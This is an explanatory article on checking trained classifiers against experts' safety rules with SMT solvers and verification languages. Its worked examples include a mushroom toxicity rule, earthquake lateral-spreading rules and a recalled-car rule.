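# Checking a trained classifier against hand-written safety rules

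## What is a domain safety rule, and why can test accuracy not settle whether a model obeys it?

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "edible" or "poisonous" for a mushroom, or "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application. It learns from labelled examples. Experts in the subject often know things that are true regardless of what those examples contain. A domain safety rule is a requirement based on such knowledge, and the classifier must meet it on every permitted input, not just on average. Checking a classifier against a rule means finding out whether the model breaks it on any permitted input. One way is to use a logical solver to analyse the model's internal structure. Another is to run the model on inputs chosen to provoke a failure.

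The main example is the rule that a mushroom with no odour and a green spore print is poisonous. A spore print is the coloured powder that a mushroom cap leaves on a sheet of paper overnight. *Chlorophyllum molybdites*, a poisonous species with green spores, looks much like the edible parasol mushroom. *Rapid and Visual Identification of Chlorophyllum molybdites With Loop-Mediated Isothermal Amplification Method* reports 55 poisoning incidents from *C. molybdites* in China in 2018, with at least 133 patients.

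The rule's premise (the "if" part) is that a mushroom has no odour and a green print, and its conclusion (the "then" part) is that the mushroom is poisonous. The rule runs in one direction only, so it implies nothing about a mushroom with a brown print. It is therefore compatible with the field guides' warning that no simple rule determines whether a mushroom is edible.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom Database* (1987), which many people have used to practise building classifiers, holds 8,124 records of hypothetical specimens from 23 species. Each record has 22 attributes (named inputs such as odour, cap colour and habitat), and 3,916 records are labelled "poisonous". The documentation includes a short list of rules by Wlodzislaw Duch, from which one can work out that 120 poisonous records lack a warning smell and 72 of those have a green print. No edible record has a green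 print, so the green-print rule concerns fewer than 1% of the records.

### A rule and a rate

A developer might also require the classifier to catch 95% of poisonous mushrooms. Whether a model meets this statistical requirement depends on the distribution, that is, how often each kind of mushroom turns up, so the same model may meet it in one forest and miss it in another. The requirement also lets the model miss up to 5% of poisonous mushrooms, no matter which ones. The green-print rule, by contrast, allows no errors and does not depend on the distribution. A model breaks it if it labels even one permitted input with no odour and a green print as edible, however rarely anyone picks such a mushroom.

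Neither requirement implies the other. A classifier that labels the 72 green-print mushroom records edible and gets every other record right catches 3,844 of the 3,916 poisonous records, or 98.2%, and its overall accuracy is 99.1%. It meets the 95% requirement but breaks the safety rule on all 72 records the rule covers. A classifier that labels everything poisonous obeys the rule but is useless, with an accuracy of 48.2%. A model should therefore have to meet both requirements.

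The kind of guarantee a system needs depends on the stakes. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) consider probabilistic guarantees plausible for uses that are not safety-critical, such as fairness towards individuals. For software in hazardous situations, they want a guarantee that there are no misclassifications, or at least a clear sign when nobody can give that guarantee.

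### What a test set can show

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of cases it labels correctly in a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, 4 of which meet the premise of a safety rule. Getting all 4 wrong lowers the model's accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. For a model with an accuracy of about 98%, the ordinary sampling error on a test of this size is roughly 0.27 points either way, so the accuracy figure cannot reveal that the model broke the rule every time it applied.

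A careful developer will pull out the 4 cases and look at them separately. If the model is wrong on even one, the matter is closed, because that case is a counterexample: a concrete input that shows the violation. But suppose that the model is right on all 4. Write p for its error rate among all cases that meet the premise. The chance of 4 correct answers in a row, if the cases are independent draws, is (1 − p)^4. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

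(1 − p)^4 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53.

So a perfect record on the 4 cases is compatible with a model that mislabels about half of all such inputs.

Medical researchers know this calculation well. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the general formula, 1 − α^(1/n), for a small trial in which none of n patients suffers a given side effect and the researcher wants confidence 1 − α. A common shortcut for the 95% bound is 3/n. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, the absence of a side effect in a trial does not make a drug free of it, and the 3/n bound applies to subgroups of patients too, such as one age group. The inputs that meet a rule's premise are a subgroup in exactly this sense. What counts is their number, and the other 9,996 test cases contribute nothing. (With only 4 cases the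 shortcut gives 75%, which is too crude, hence the exact formula.)

The exact formula also shows how large a test set would have to be if premise cases keep turning up at 4 per 10,000:

| Premise cases, all labelled correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate within the premise | Size of test set needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 10,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 75,000 |
| 299 | 1% | about 750,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 7.5 million |

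The mushroom data are only slightly better than this. If a developer sets aside a fifth of the records for testing, about 14 of the 72 green-print records land in the test set. If the model classifies all 14 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for such records is 19%. That bound is too low, because the formula assumes independent draws, whereas the records are hypothetical specimens based on descriptions of only 23 species, so many are close variants of one another.

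Collecting 300 odourless mushrooms with green spore prints would give a far better test than a random sample, and it may be the best test available where nobody can inspect the model. But it would still only estimate a failure rate for mushrooms like the ones collected, and no finite number of successes brings the upper bound on that rate to zero. The rule covers every permitted combination of the other attributes. With odour and spore colour fixed, the documented values of the remaining 20 attributes allow about 17 trillion combinations. Many of these cannot occur in nature, and an expert may want to exclude them, but the rule would still cover vastly more cases than the 72 records. Where an attribute is a number, such as groundwater depth, there are too many possible inputs to list.

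### How the models produce an answer where there are no data

Much of the work on checking rules concerns models built from decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about single attributes, such as whether there is an odour or whether the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which stores the tree's output. A tree with d questions on every path has 2^d leaves. Since each question splits the inputs along one attribute, the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, and the boxes together cover every possible input.

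A single large tree tends to follow its training examples too closely and do worse on new ones. A tree ensemble reduces this problem by adding or averaging the outputs of many trees. In a random forest, each tree trains on a random part of the examples and attributes, and the forest averages the results. In a gradient-boosted ensemble, the trees are trained one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds their outputs. Boosted trees are usually shallow, with 2 to 10 levels, and there are more of them. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that, for checking the finished model, the two kinds of ensemble differ only in that a forest divides the sum of the outputs by the number of trees.

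The resulting number is the score, and a score above zero means the model predicts the hazardous class. (For a random forest that averages probabilities, subtracting 0.5 from the average gives a score with the same meaning.) Suppose an ensemble has three trees and classifies an odourless mushroom with a green spore print. One tree outputs +0.6 because of the green print. The other two don't test spore colour and output −0.4 each, because most odourless mushrooms in the training data are edible. The score is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the model labels the mushroom edible. The ensemble breaks the rule even though one of its trees contains the right pattern, so finding a sensible-looking branch in one tree doesn't show that the whole model obeys the rule.

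Expert rules tend to matter most where data are sparse. A tree's boxes cover every possible input, so it has an output even for inputs unlike anything in the training set. Training selects questions and leaf values that reduce the total error over the examples. A combination of attributes with 4 examples has almost no effect on that total, and a combination with none has no effect, so the tree's output there is a by-product of choices that suited the data elsewhere. Where examples are plentiful, the model will usually have learned the expert's pattern already, so the rule adds little.

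*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026), which concerns ground failure in earthquakes, sets one rule whose premise only 4 training observations meet. It also reports that an earlier model with about 84% accuracy predicted lower risk for stronger shaking, specifically in regions where data were sparse.

Expert knowledge is not sparse in the same places as the data, because it often has a different origin. It may come from chemistry, mechanics, or news that postdates the data. *Silas* (Bride, Hóu and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a tool for building and checking tree ensembles, gives an example of the last kind. A classifier predicts whether a used car at auction is a good buy. A manufacturer then discovers a fault in one car model from one production year and recalls every such car. The dealer now has a rule never to rate these cars a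 good buy, which the old sales records would not necessarily reflect. But when data are sparse, few records support either the classifier's answer or the expert's, so a disagreement between them does not by itself prove the classifier wrong.

### What a solver does instead

A test set samples the inputs. An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") treats them all at once. It is a program that takes a formula mixing logic and arithmetic and decides whether any values of the variables make the formula true. If such values exist, the formula is satisfiable and the solver returns an example. If none exist, the formula is unsatisfiable. Here are three conditions on two numbers, the first two of them from an example of Kumar's:

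```
x + y > 10
x < 0
y < 10
```

The conditions x + y > 10 and x < 0 can be satisfied together, for example by x = −1 and y = 12. Adding y < 10 makes the formula unsatisfiable, because if x is negative and the sum exceeds 10, then y must exceed 10. Nobody could establish this by trying pairs of numbers, since there are infinitely many, but this one-line deduction covers them all.

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then statements, so one can translate it, or a sum of trees, exactly into a formula of this kind. For the mushroom rule, the solver checks whether any permitted input has no odour, a green spore print and a score of zero or less. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns a specific mushroom that the model wrongly clears. If it is unsatisfiable, no such mushroom exists among the trillions of combinations, and the solver can establish this without checking each one. The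 result does not depend on how rare such mushrooms are. However, the computing time can grow steeply with the size of the ensemble.

### The proposal of 2018 and the first tools

Checking whether learned trees obey a user's rules is a fairly recent idea. In the position paper *Automated Reasoning for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Maria Paola Bonacina asked how researchers might connect the statistical inferences of machine learning with the logical inferences of automated reasoning. Bride, Dong and colleagues proposed an answer in 2018 in *Towards Dependable and Explainable Machine Learning Using Automated Reasoning*. After reviewing the common types of model, they chose tree ensembles, which perform well on tabular data and can be translated exactly into logic. The conditions on the path from a tree's root to a leaf together make a formula for that branch, and joining the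 formulas of all branches that end in one class gives the tree's full grounds for choosing that class. An SMT solver can then compare these formulas with requirements the user has written. Their example was a model that judges whether a computer in a network is secure, where the owner has their own security requirements.

The proposal was a sketch that covered verification in one paragraph. Its worked example, on the records of 768 patients in a diabetes study, extracts explanations from a random forest but does not check any requirement. The four authors also wrote that they knew of no earlier use of automated reasoning in machine learning. This was too strong, because Pulina and Tacchella had already applied SMT solvers to neural networks, and Katz and colleagues had verified safety properties of a 300-node network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The proposal was new in combining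 tree ensembles with the user's own requirements.

In the same year, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani presented VoRF in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*. VoRF checks a random forest's output for every feasible combination of paths through its trees, without using an SMT solver. This was practical for up to 25 trees of depth 20 on data with few attributes. Their 2019 successor tool, VoTE, extended the method to gradient boosting. They checked two generic properties, that outputs stay within a plausible range and that small disturbances of the input leave the class unchanged, and acknowledged that safety engineers normally require more.

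Silas, also from 2019, came closer to the proposal. Its Model Audit module passes the trees and the user's specification to Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Bride and colleagues used it to check the rule about recalled cars on ensembles of up to 1,000 trees in under 20 minutes. Such rules still received little attention. As late as 2026, Kumar described all earlier verification of tree ensembles as work on robustness or generic sensitivity, overlooking the check of the recalled-car rule.

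## How is a safety rule written as a logical assertion?

Before a solver can use a safety rule, someone has to translate the expert's sentence into an assertion, a formula that is either true or false of a given model.

The expert's claim that a mushroom with no odour and a green spore print is poisonous is about mushrooms. The assertion has to be about the model, so "is poisonous" becomes "the model labels it poisonous". Let x stand for the 22 attribute values of one mushroom and f(x) for the class the model assigns to it. The premise joins two conditions with ∧ ("and"), and an arrow ("if ... then") links it to the conclusion:

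(odour = none ∧ spore print = green) → f(x) = poisonous

This is still a statement about a single mushroom. Putting "∀x ∈ X" ("for every x in X") in front makes it a statement about the whole input domain X, the set of inputs over which the rule must hold:

∀x ∈ X: (odour = none ∧ spore print = green) → f(x) = poisonous

An if-then statement is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false. Since a solver searches for values that make a formula true, the developer gives it the negation of the rule, where ∃ means "there is":

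∃x ∈ X: odour = none ∧ spore print = green ∧ f(x) = edible

The values in a rule must match the codes in the data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's mushroom data abbreviates each value to a letter. A green spore print is "r", while "g" stands for grey among the stalk colours. If a developer writes "spore print = g", no mushroom can meet the premise, so the assertion is true of every model, including one that labels everything edible.

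The expert should also ask whether the premise needs both conditions. The Missouri Department of Conservation's *mushroom hunting* page warns that mushrooms with a pleasant smell can be poisonous, and it names a green-spored species as a common cause of poisoning. This supports a broader rule, "green spore print → poisonous". The mushroom data also support it, since no edible record has a green print. Every condition added to a premise with "and" weakens the rule, because fewer inputs meet the premise. The broader rule therefore implies the one about odourless mushrooms, but a model that satisfies only the narrower rule may classify a green-spored mushroom that smells of almonds as edible.

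### The contrapositive, and the pair of conditions in Silas

Every if-then statement has an equivalent contrapositive, which reverses the two parts and negates both. With two classes, "not poisonous" is "edible", so the mushroom rule becomes:

∀x ∈ X: f(x) = edible → ¬(odour = none ∧ spore print = green)

The sign ¬ means "not". In words, any mushroom the model classifies as edible must either have an odour or have a print of some other colour. The same mushrooms violate both versions, so either can be used, whichever is more convenient.

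Silas, the tool that checked the rule about recalled cars, uses the contrapositive form. A specification in Silas is a pair of conditions on the inputs, written ⟨s⊥, s⊤⟩, with one condition for each predicted class. Every input that the model labels negative must satisfy s⊥, and every input that it labels positive must satisfy s⊤:

∀x ∈ X: (f(x) = negative → s⊥(x)) ∧ (f(x) = positive → s⊤(x))

Bride and colleagues print the formula with s⊥ in both places. This is a misprint, because the sentence before the formula assigns s⊤ to positive predictions. As printed, the formula would require every input to satisfy the same condition whatever the model predicted, so it would not test the model.

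For the mushroom rule, let "positive" mean poisonous. Then s⊥ is ¬(odour = none ∧ spore print = green), and s⊤ is simply "true", because the rule places no condition on mushrooms that the model labels poisonous. In the recalled-car rule, the condition sits on the other side:

(y = positive) → ¬(make = B ∧ model = C ∧ year = YY)

Here y is the predicted class. The formula matches what the dealer wants only if "positive" means a good buy. If the data used "positive" for bad buys, the same formula would forbid classifying a recalled car as a bad buy.

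The pair can hold several rules. If two rules both require the label "poisonous", their negated premises go into s⊥, joined by "and". A rule that requires "edible" puts its negated premise into s⊤. Before anyone trains a model, a solver can find contradictory rules by checking whether X contains an input that fails both conditions. For example, one rule might require "poisonous" for every green print and another "edible" for every almond smell. A mushroom with both features fails s⊥ if the model labels it edible and fails s⊤ if the model labels it poisonous, so no model can satisfy both rules.

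### What a condition may contain

In the grammar of Silas, a term is a constant, an attribute, or an arithmetic combination of terms using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or square roots. A basic formula either compares two terms (with <, ≤, =, > or ≥) or states that an attribute's value belongs to a set, written var ∈ C. Bride and colleagues use set membership for categories and comparisons for numbers. For example, a premise that covers every mushroom without a warning smell could read odour ∈ {none, almond, anise}. The connectives are "not", "and", "or", "if ... then" and "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true.

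Wang, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Tree Ensemble Property Verification from A Testing Perspective*, use a much narrower form. Their premise gives each numeric attribute a lower and an upper limit, either of which may be infinite, and their conclusion names one class:

(α₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ β₁ ∧ ... ∧ αₙ ≤ xₙ ≤ βₙ) → y = c

The premise is a box in the input space, so the rule is an implication that any input in the box must receive a given label. For example, if two cars are less than 5 metres apart and both are travelling faster than 120 km/h, traffic experts expect a collision, and the model must predict one.

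A box is convenient because the inputs that reach a leaf of a decision tree also form a box, and it is easy to check whether two boxes overlap. But a box can only limit each attribute separately. Two cars driving one behind the other at the same speed keep their distance, so a better collision rule would use the difference between their speeds. A single box cannot express a condition like speed₁ − speed₂ > 30, which Silas's grammar allows. An "or" in the premise is less of a problem, since the developer can write two boxes and check each.

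Wang and colleagues also give a doctor's rule for diagnosing diabetes, which sets limits on seven of the eight attributes in the data. One condition is that the patient has had between 7.51 and 10.65 pregnancies. No doctor would choose such limits, so the example illustrates the form of a rule better than it does expert knowledge. The researchers generated the rules for their larger experiment at random, explaining that they were not domain experts.

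### The shapes of rules

What a rule compares affects how it can be checked. Kumar sorts four rules about lateral spreading (the sideways movement of ground towards a riverbank or other open face in an earthquake) into single thresholds, compound conditions and monotonicity. This section adds two more types, exclusions and bounds on the score. In this table, s(x) is the score.

| Shape | Rule in words | Assertion, for every permitted input |
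|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Where groundwater is deeper than 5 m, do not predict spreading | depth > 5 → s(x) ≤ 0 |
| Conjunction | Far from an open face and under weak shaking, do not predict spreading | distance > 2.5 ∧ shaking < 0.35 → s(x) ≤ 0 |
| Exclusion | Never rate a recalled car a good buy | make = B ∧ model = C ∧ year = YY → f(x) ≠ good buy |
| Bound on the score | Give an odourless mushroom with a green print at least a 90% probability of being poisonous | odour = none ∧ spore print = green → s(x) ≥ 2.2 |
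| Monotonicity | Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk | x and x′ differ only in shaking ∧ shaking ≤ shaking′ → s(x) ≤ s(x′) |

Kumar's threshold and conjunction rules forbid false alarms, while the mushroom rule forbids a missed hazard. They have the same logical form, except that the inequality in the conclusion is reversed.

Kumar chose cautious thresholds. Earlier research had found that liquefaction (the loss of strength in wet, shaken soil) has negligible effects at the surface when groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 metres, and he set the limit at 5 metres. The 2.5 km threshold in the distance rule exceeds the longest spread documented in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The shaking threshold of 0.35 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity) is below 0.37 g, the weakest shaking at which anyone confirmed spreading there. These margins narrow each rule's premise, so the rule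 covers fewer sites but is more likely to be true of all of them.

He also wrote a second version of the distance rule, with the added condition that the slope is below 0.1%. Any model that obeys the first version also obeys this one, but when a model breaks the first, checking the second shows whether the problem persists on nearly flat ground, where there is least reason to expect spreading.

A rule that excludes one class is equivalent to requiring the other when there are only two classes, but it is weaker when there are three or more. For example, a mushroom model with a third class, "uncertain", could satisfy "never label this edible" by choosing "uncertain", but that would break the original rule, which requires "poisonous". A developer who adds a class should therefore review the old rules.

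A conclusion about a class is a bound on the score, with the limit at zero. Other limits are useful when a person acts on the predicted probability. Many boosted models compute a score s in log-odds, where the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a probability of 90% corresponds to a score of ln 9, or about 2.2. The limit must be on the model's own scale, since a random forest whose score is an average probability minus 0.5 can never reach 2.2.

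A monotonicity rule compares two inputs, so a counterexample is a pair, for example two sites with the same groundwater depth, distance and slope, where the site with stronger shaking gets the lower score. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, show how to write this as a formula for a solver. The formula contains two copies of the ensemble, each with its own variables. It requires all attributes except one to be equal, that one to be larger in the second copy, and the second copy's output to be smaller.

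Kumar's rule compares scores. A rule that compared classes would be weaker, because it would allow the score to fall as the shaking increased, as long as the score did not go from above zero to zero or below.

Fairness rules can have the same two-input structure. *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a testing tool, considers the requirement that changing only a person's gender must not change the class. Computer scientists use the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement that compares the outputs for several inputs.

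### Choices that change the meaning

Two developers can start from the same expert's sentence and write assertions so different that a model passes one and fails the other. The assertions usually differ in details that the sentence doesn't specify.

Kumar checks his rules over an input domain of groundwater depths from 0.37 to 6.05 m, distances up to 3.29 km, slopes up to 10.5% and shaking from 0.33 to 0.57 g. These limits cover 7,289 of the 7,291 observed sites, but they narrow the rules considerably. "Deeper than 5 m" becomes "between 5 and 6.05 m", and "shaking below 0.35 g" becomes a strip only 0.02 g wide. A proof over this domain does not apply to a site where the groundwater is 8 m deep. One of the two excluded sites had the weakest shaking of all, 0.329 g, which is at the low end of the range, where the distance rule applies.

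Limits on single attributes often don't rule out impossible combinations of values, so Devos and colleagues add background knowledge to the query as further conditions. In football data, for instance, a cross must end in the opponents' penalty box. Without these conditions, a solver may return an input that satisfies the formula but cannot occur. Attributes that take only whole numbers need a condition too, or the solver may return a patient with 8.3 pregnancies.

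Whether a limit is strict (<) or non-strict (≤) can determine whether a model satisfies a rule. Suppose a tree predicts spreading when groundwater is at most 5 metres deep and no spreading when it is deeper. The tree satisfies the rule "deeper than 5 m → no spreading" but violates "5 m or deeper → no spreading", because it predicts spreading at exactly 5 metres. The two-car rule, as stated in words, covers distances of less than 5 metres, but the formula that Wang and colleagues define allows only ≤, so the formal version also covers cars exactly 5 metres apart.

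The developer must write the conclusion with the same care. If a score of exactly zero means "edible", the assertion for the mushroom rule must require s(x) > 0, because s(x) ≥ 0 would allow a violation. If a model has several classes and picks the one with the highest output, the developer must also decide what happens in a tie.

Rounding can slightly shift a rule's limit. XGBoost, a widely used program for training boosted trees, stores numbers in 32 bits, whereas SMT solvers calculate exactly. The 32-bit number closest to 0.35 is about 0.349999994. A site recorded at 0.35 g should not meet the premise "shaking < 0.35", but it will if the solver compares its stored value with exactly 0.35. Kumar avoids such mismatches by rounding all thresholds and inputs to 32 bits before the check.

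Kumar's data give distances in kilometres. If a developer wrote the condition as distance > 2500, meaning metres, no permitted site would meet it, so every model would pass.

Developers usually rescale a neural network's inputs before training, so the limits in a safety rule must be rescaled too. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that steers a car in a crosswind. Its two inputs are the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position across the road. The readings run from −4 to 4 metres, and the software rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The safety rule applies when both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre of the road. On the network's scale, these limits are (−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375 and (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625. If someone put 3.25 into the query without rescaling it, every input between 0 and 1 would satisfy the condition, and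 the rule would also cover readings between 3.25 and 4 metres from the centre.

A rule about an attribute has no obvious meaning when that attribute is blank. The used-car data contain 149,271 missing values for 72,983 cars, about two per car. If a car has the recalled make and model but no production year, it does not literally meet the premise "year = YY", so the rule allows the model to rate it a good buy. A cautious dealer would write year ∈ {YY, missing} instead, so that the rule also covers cars that might have been recalled. The developer could also exclude incomplete records from the input domain, but then the check would not cover them.

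The assertion must also match how the software handles missing values. If the software replaces a missing year with the most common one before the model receives the record, the rule applies to the filled-in year and can miss a recalled car. XGBoost leaves the value blank and stores a default branch for missing values at each question. A formula that only compares numbers omits those branches, so it also needs a true-or-false variable for each attribute that can be missing.

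**Categories.** Most learning programs require numbers, so developers often replace a category with a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each value. This is called one-hot encoding. The spore print has nine possible colours, so it becomes nine columns, exactly one of which should contain a 1. By default, a solver treats the columns as nine separate variables with 2⁹ = 512 combinations, only 9 of which describe a real spore print. It might return a mushroom whose print is both green and brown, or has no colour.

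The remedy is an exactly-one constraint. If each column is restricted to 0 or 1, it is enough to require that the columns add up to 1:

black + brown + buff + chocolate + green + orange + purple + white + yellow = 1

Devos and colleagues point out that inputs that break such constraints are uninformative and can also distort the results, because combinations of branches that no real input could follow can produce extremely large outputs. The restriction to 0 or 1 matters just as much for a neural network, because without it a solver that works with real numbers could return a print that is half green and half brown. Some developers instead number the colours from 1 to 9 in a single column, in which case the value must be a whole number in that range.

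### Notations for people and for solvers

Few domain experts write formulas with ∀ and ∧, so several tools offer notations closer to ordinary programming. MLCheck uses Python, with one function for premises and another for conclusions. One of the listings in the paper has the same shape as the mushroom rule: certain attributes have fixed values, and the model must then predict a fixed class. With mushroom values filled in, it reads:

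```
T = ['odour', 'spore_print']
t = {'odour': 'none', 'spore_print': 'green'}
z = 'poisonous'
for f in T:
    Assume('x[f] == t[f]', t, f)
Assert('mut.predict(x) == z', z)
```

`mut` stands for "model under test". Each call to `Assume` adds a condition on the input, and MLCheck joins these conditions with "and". `Assert` specifies what the output must be. MLCheck then builds the formula "assume and not assert" and passes it to a solver.

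Sharma and colleagues wrote the original listing to describe a trojan attack, in which someone tampers with the training so that a pattern of pixels always produces the class the attacker wants. The assertion is true of a model that the attacker has fully compromised, so a counterexample is a good result because it shows that the attack sometimes fails.

For a hyperproperty, the developer names two inputs, x and y, and the tool makes one copy of the model's formula for each. The paper's listing for the gender rule contains an error. Its loop should make all the other attributes equal, but it runs over `range(0, f_size - 1)`, which in Python leaves out the last attribute. The listing as printed therefore requires the same class even for two people who differ in both gender and that attribute. The formula that the paper gives as the translation constrains every attribute, as the definition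 requires.

The Vehicle language is a notation for neural networks. A specification declares the network with `@network` and the rule with `@property`, while `@parameter` and `@dataset` introduce values that the user supplies later. For a network that predicts lateral spreading from four attributes, the core of the groundwater rule could look like this:

```
@network
score : Tensor Real [4] -> Tensor Real [1]

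@property
deepWater : Bool
deepWater = forall x . permitted x and x ! depth > 5
            => score (normalise x) ! 0 <= 0
```

The developer defines `permitted` (the input domain), `normalise` (the rescaling) and `depth` (the position of that attribute in the input) elsewhere in the file. An engineer can review the rule in metres without knowing how the network rescales its inputs. The Vehicle compiler then translates it into the network's own scale. In the example of the car in a crosswind, the rule requires that the network's output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, stays between −1.25 and 1.25. Let y₀ be the output and x₀ and x₁ the rescaled readings, so that the readings in metres are 8x₀ − 4 and 8x₁ − 4. The sum in the rule becomes

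y₀ + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4

A violation means this sum is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. The compiler therefore produces two queries, one with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75 and the other with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≥ 5.25. The network satisfies the rule only if neither query has a solution. If one does, Vehicle converts the solution back into metres.

Vehicle accepts only rules that its solver, Marabou, can handle. The constraints must be linear, so a rule that multiplies two attributes causes an error, although Silas's grammar allows it. Vehicle also rejects rules that alternate "for every" and "there is", such as "for every refused applicant there is a higher income at which the model would grant the loan". Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle treats a network's numbers as exact real numbers, whereas networks run on rounded ones, and that how best to deal with this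 is an open problem.

Most solvers for neural networks read a simpler format called VNN-LIB. Its first version allowed only one network with one input and one output and had no formal grammar, so different solvers accepted incompatible variants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the grammar and the meaning of each query. The new version also requires the user to declare the number type of each input and output, such as 32-bit floating point, and rejects comparisons between different types.

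The most useful addition for safety rules is the `equal-to` declaration, which introduces a second copy of the same network. Users of version 1.0 had to merge two copies into one model file before they could check monotonicity, so the file they checked was not the one they deployed. In the new format, the search for a violation of the shaking rule looks like this, without the limits of the input domain:

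```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [4])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network f-copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [4])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))   ; same groundwater depth
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))   ; same distance
(assert (== X[2] U[2]))   ; same slope
(assert (< X[3] U[3]))    ; stronger shaking in the copy
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))    ; but a lower score
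```

The word "assert" can be confusing because MLCheck uses `Assert` to introduce what the model must do, while the asserted lines in a VNN-LIB query together describe a violation. A solution to the query means that the model breaks the rule. VNN-LIB also identifies attributes only by numbered position, which makes it easy to constrain the wrong one. It is therefore safer to write and review a rule in a language such as Vehicle and let a compiler produce the query.

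One can also apply a rule to the training data, with the recorded label in place of f(x) and the list of records in place of X. *Don't Blame the Model, Verify the Data* (2026) studies how to do this with solvers. It compares styles of specification and ways of encoding the data, and provides more than 400 test problems for solvers. Its premise is that a model trained on data that violate a specification will probably violate it too. A model can also break a rule that its training data satisfy, such as the green-print rule, which holds for all 8,124 mushroom records.

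## What counts as a violation, and what does a pass mean?

The negated rule describes a set of inputs, the violation set V:

V = {x ∈ X : premise(x) ∧ f(x) ≠ hazardous class}

For the mushroom rule, V contains every permitted mushroom with no odour and a green spore print that the model labels edible. For rules with another kind of conclusion, such as Kumar's rules against false alarms, the last condition is instead that the output breaks the rule's conclusion. The model violates the rule if V contains at least one input and satisfies it if V is empty. The inputs in V need not be recorded cases, so a model that labels all 72 green-print records correctly still violates the rule if it labels one other permitted combination with no odour and a green spore print edible.

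### Two weaker standards

A developer could be more lenient and count a violation only when a recorded case lies in V. This is easy to check, and nobody can dismiss the counterexample as unrealistic. But the verdict depends on which cases were collected. Only one of Kumar's training observations meets the premise of his flat-ground rule, so by this standard a model passes if it gets that one site right. If a surveyor later adds a second site, the same model may fail.

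Another option is to tolerate violations up to some rate, for example by requiring that an input drawn from an assumed distribution has less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling in V. This makes sense when somebody knows the distribution and can say how many errors are acceptable. But even a rate of zero does not make V empty. The earlier tree that broke the rule "5 metres or deeper → no spreading" did so only at exactly 5 metres. If depth varies continuously, the probability of such a site is zero. But surveyors tend to round depths, so a real database may contain many sites recorded as "5.0".

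There is a serious argument for measuring how often a model violates a rule instead of whether it ever does. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, point out that most benchmark models are unfair by the usual definitions, so a developer learns little from one more counterexample. Some requirements are also almost impossible to meet strictly. If a small change in income must never change the class, every model whose decision depends on an income threshold fails at that threshold.

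Domain safety rules rarely have this defect. A model can satisfy the mushroom rule by labelling every input that meets the premise poisonous, however it classifies other inputs. Since a model can achieve an empty V, it is reasonable to require one and to use rates to judge how bad a violation is.

### Impossible inputs

Without an exactly-one constraint on the odour columns, the solver may return a mushroom that has no odour and also smells of almonds. No such mushroom exists, so it does not count as a violation. The developer should add the missing constraint to X and repeat the check rather than discard the result and declare the rule satisfied, because the solver may have stopped at this input even though a real counterexample exists.

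The background knowledge that Devos and colleagues add to a query includes both facts about the subject and constraints that follow from how the data was encoded. For example, a text classifier may have one column for the phrase "free money" and one for each of its words, in which case the phrase column can be 1 only if both word columns are 1. Their football data had too many domain constraints to list in full, such as the rule that a player cannot take a penalty with his hands. They therefore suggest that an expert repeatedly check what the solver returns and add any missing constraint that the result breaks.

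Every added constraint shrinks X. This can turn a violation into a pass but never a pass into a violation, so a mistaken constraint can hide a dangerous input. Suppose a developer has mushroom records from a region where nobody has recorded a green-spored species, and restricts the spore print to the colours in those records. No permitted mushroom then meets the rule's premise, so every model passes. A constraint should exclude only inputs that cannot occur, not every input missing from the records.

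Which inputs reach the model also depends on the surrounding software. If a web form lets users tick two odours, the impossible mushroom will still reach the model. The developer should then either make the form reject such entries or keep them in X and check the rule on them too.

### Possible inputs far from the data

Wang and colleagues found a counterexample to the doctor's diabetes rule described earlier, a 21-year-old woman who has been pregnant 8 times and has a plasma glucose of 157.64 and a body mass index of 28.61. The rule requires the model to diagnose her as diabetic, but the model labels her negative. The rule covers her because it sets no limit on age. The tool took her record from a generative network, a model trained to produce artificial records that resemble the real ones, yet very few such patients can exist.

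She could exist, so she belongs to V and the violation counts. If the doctor never meant the rule to cover her, he should add an age condition to the premise and disclose the change.

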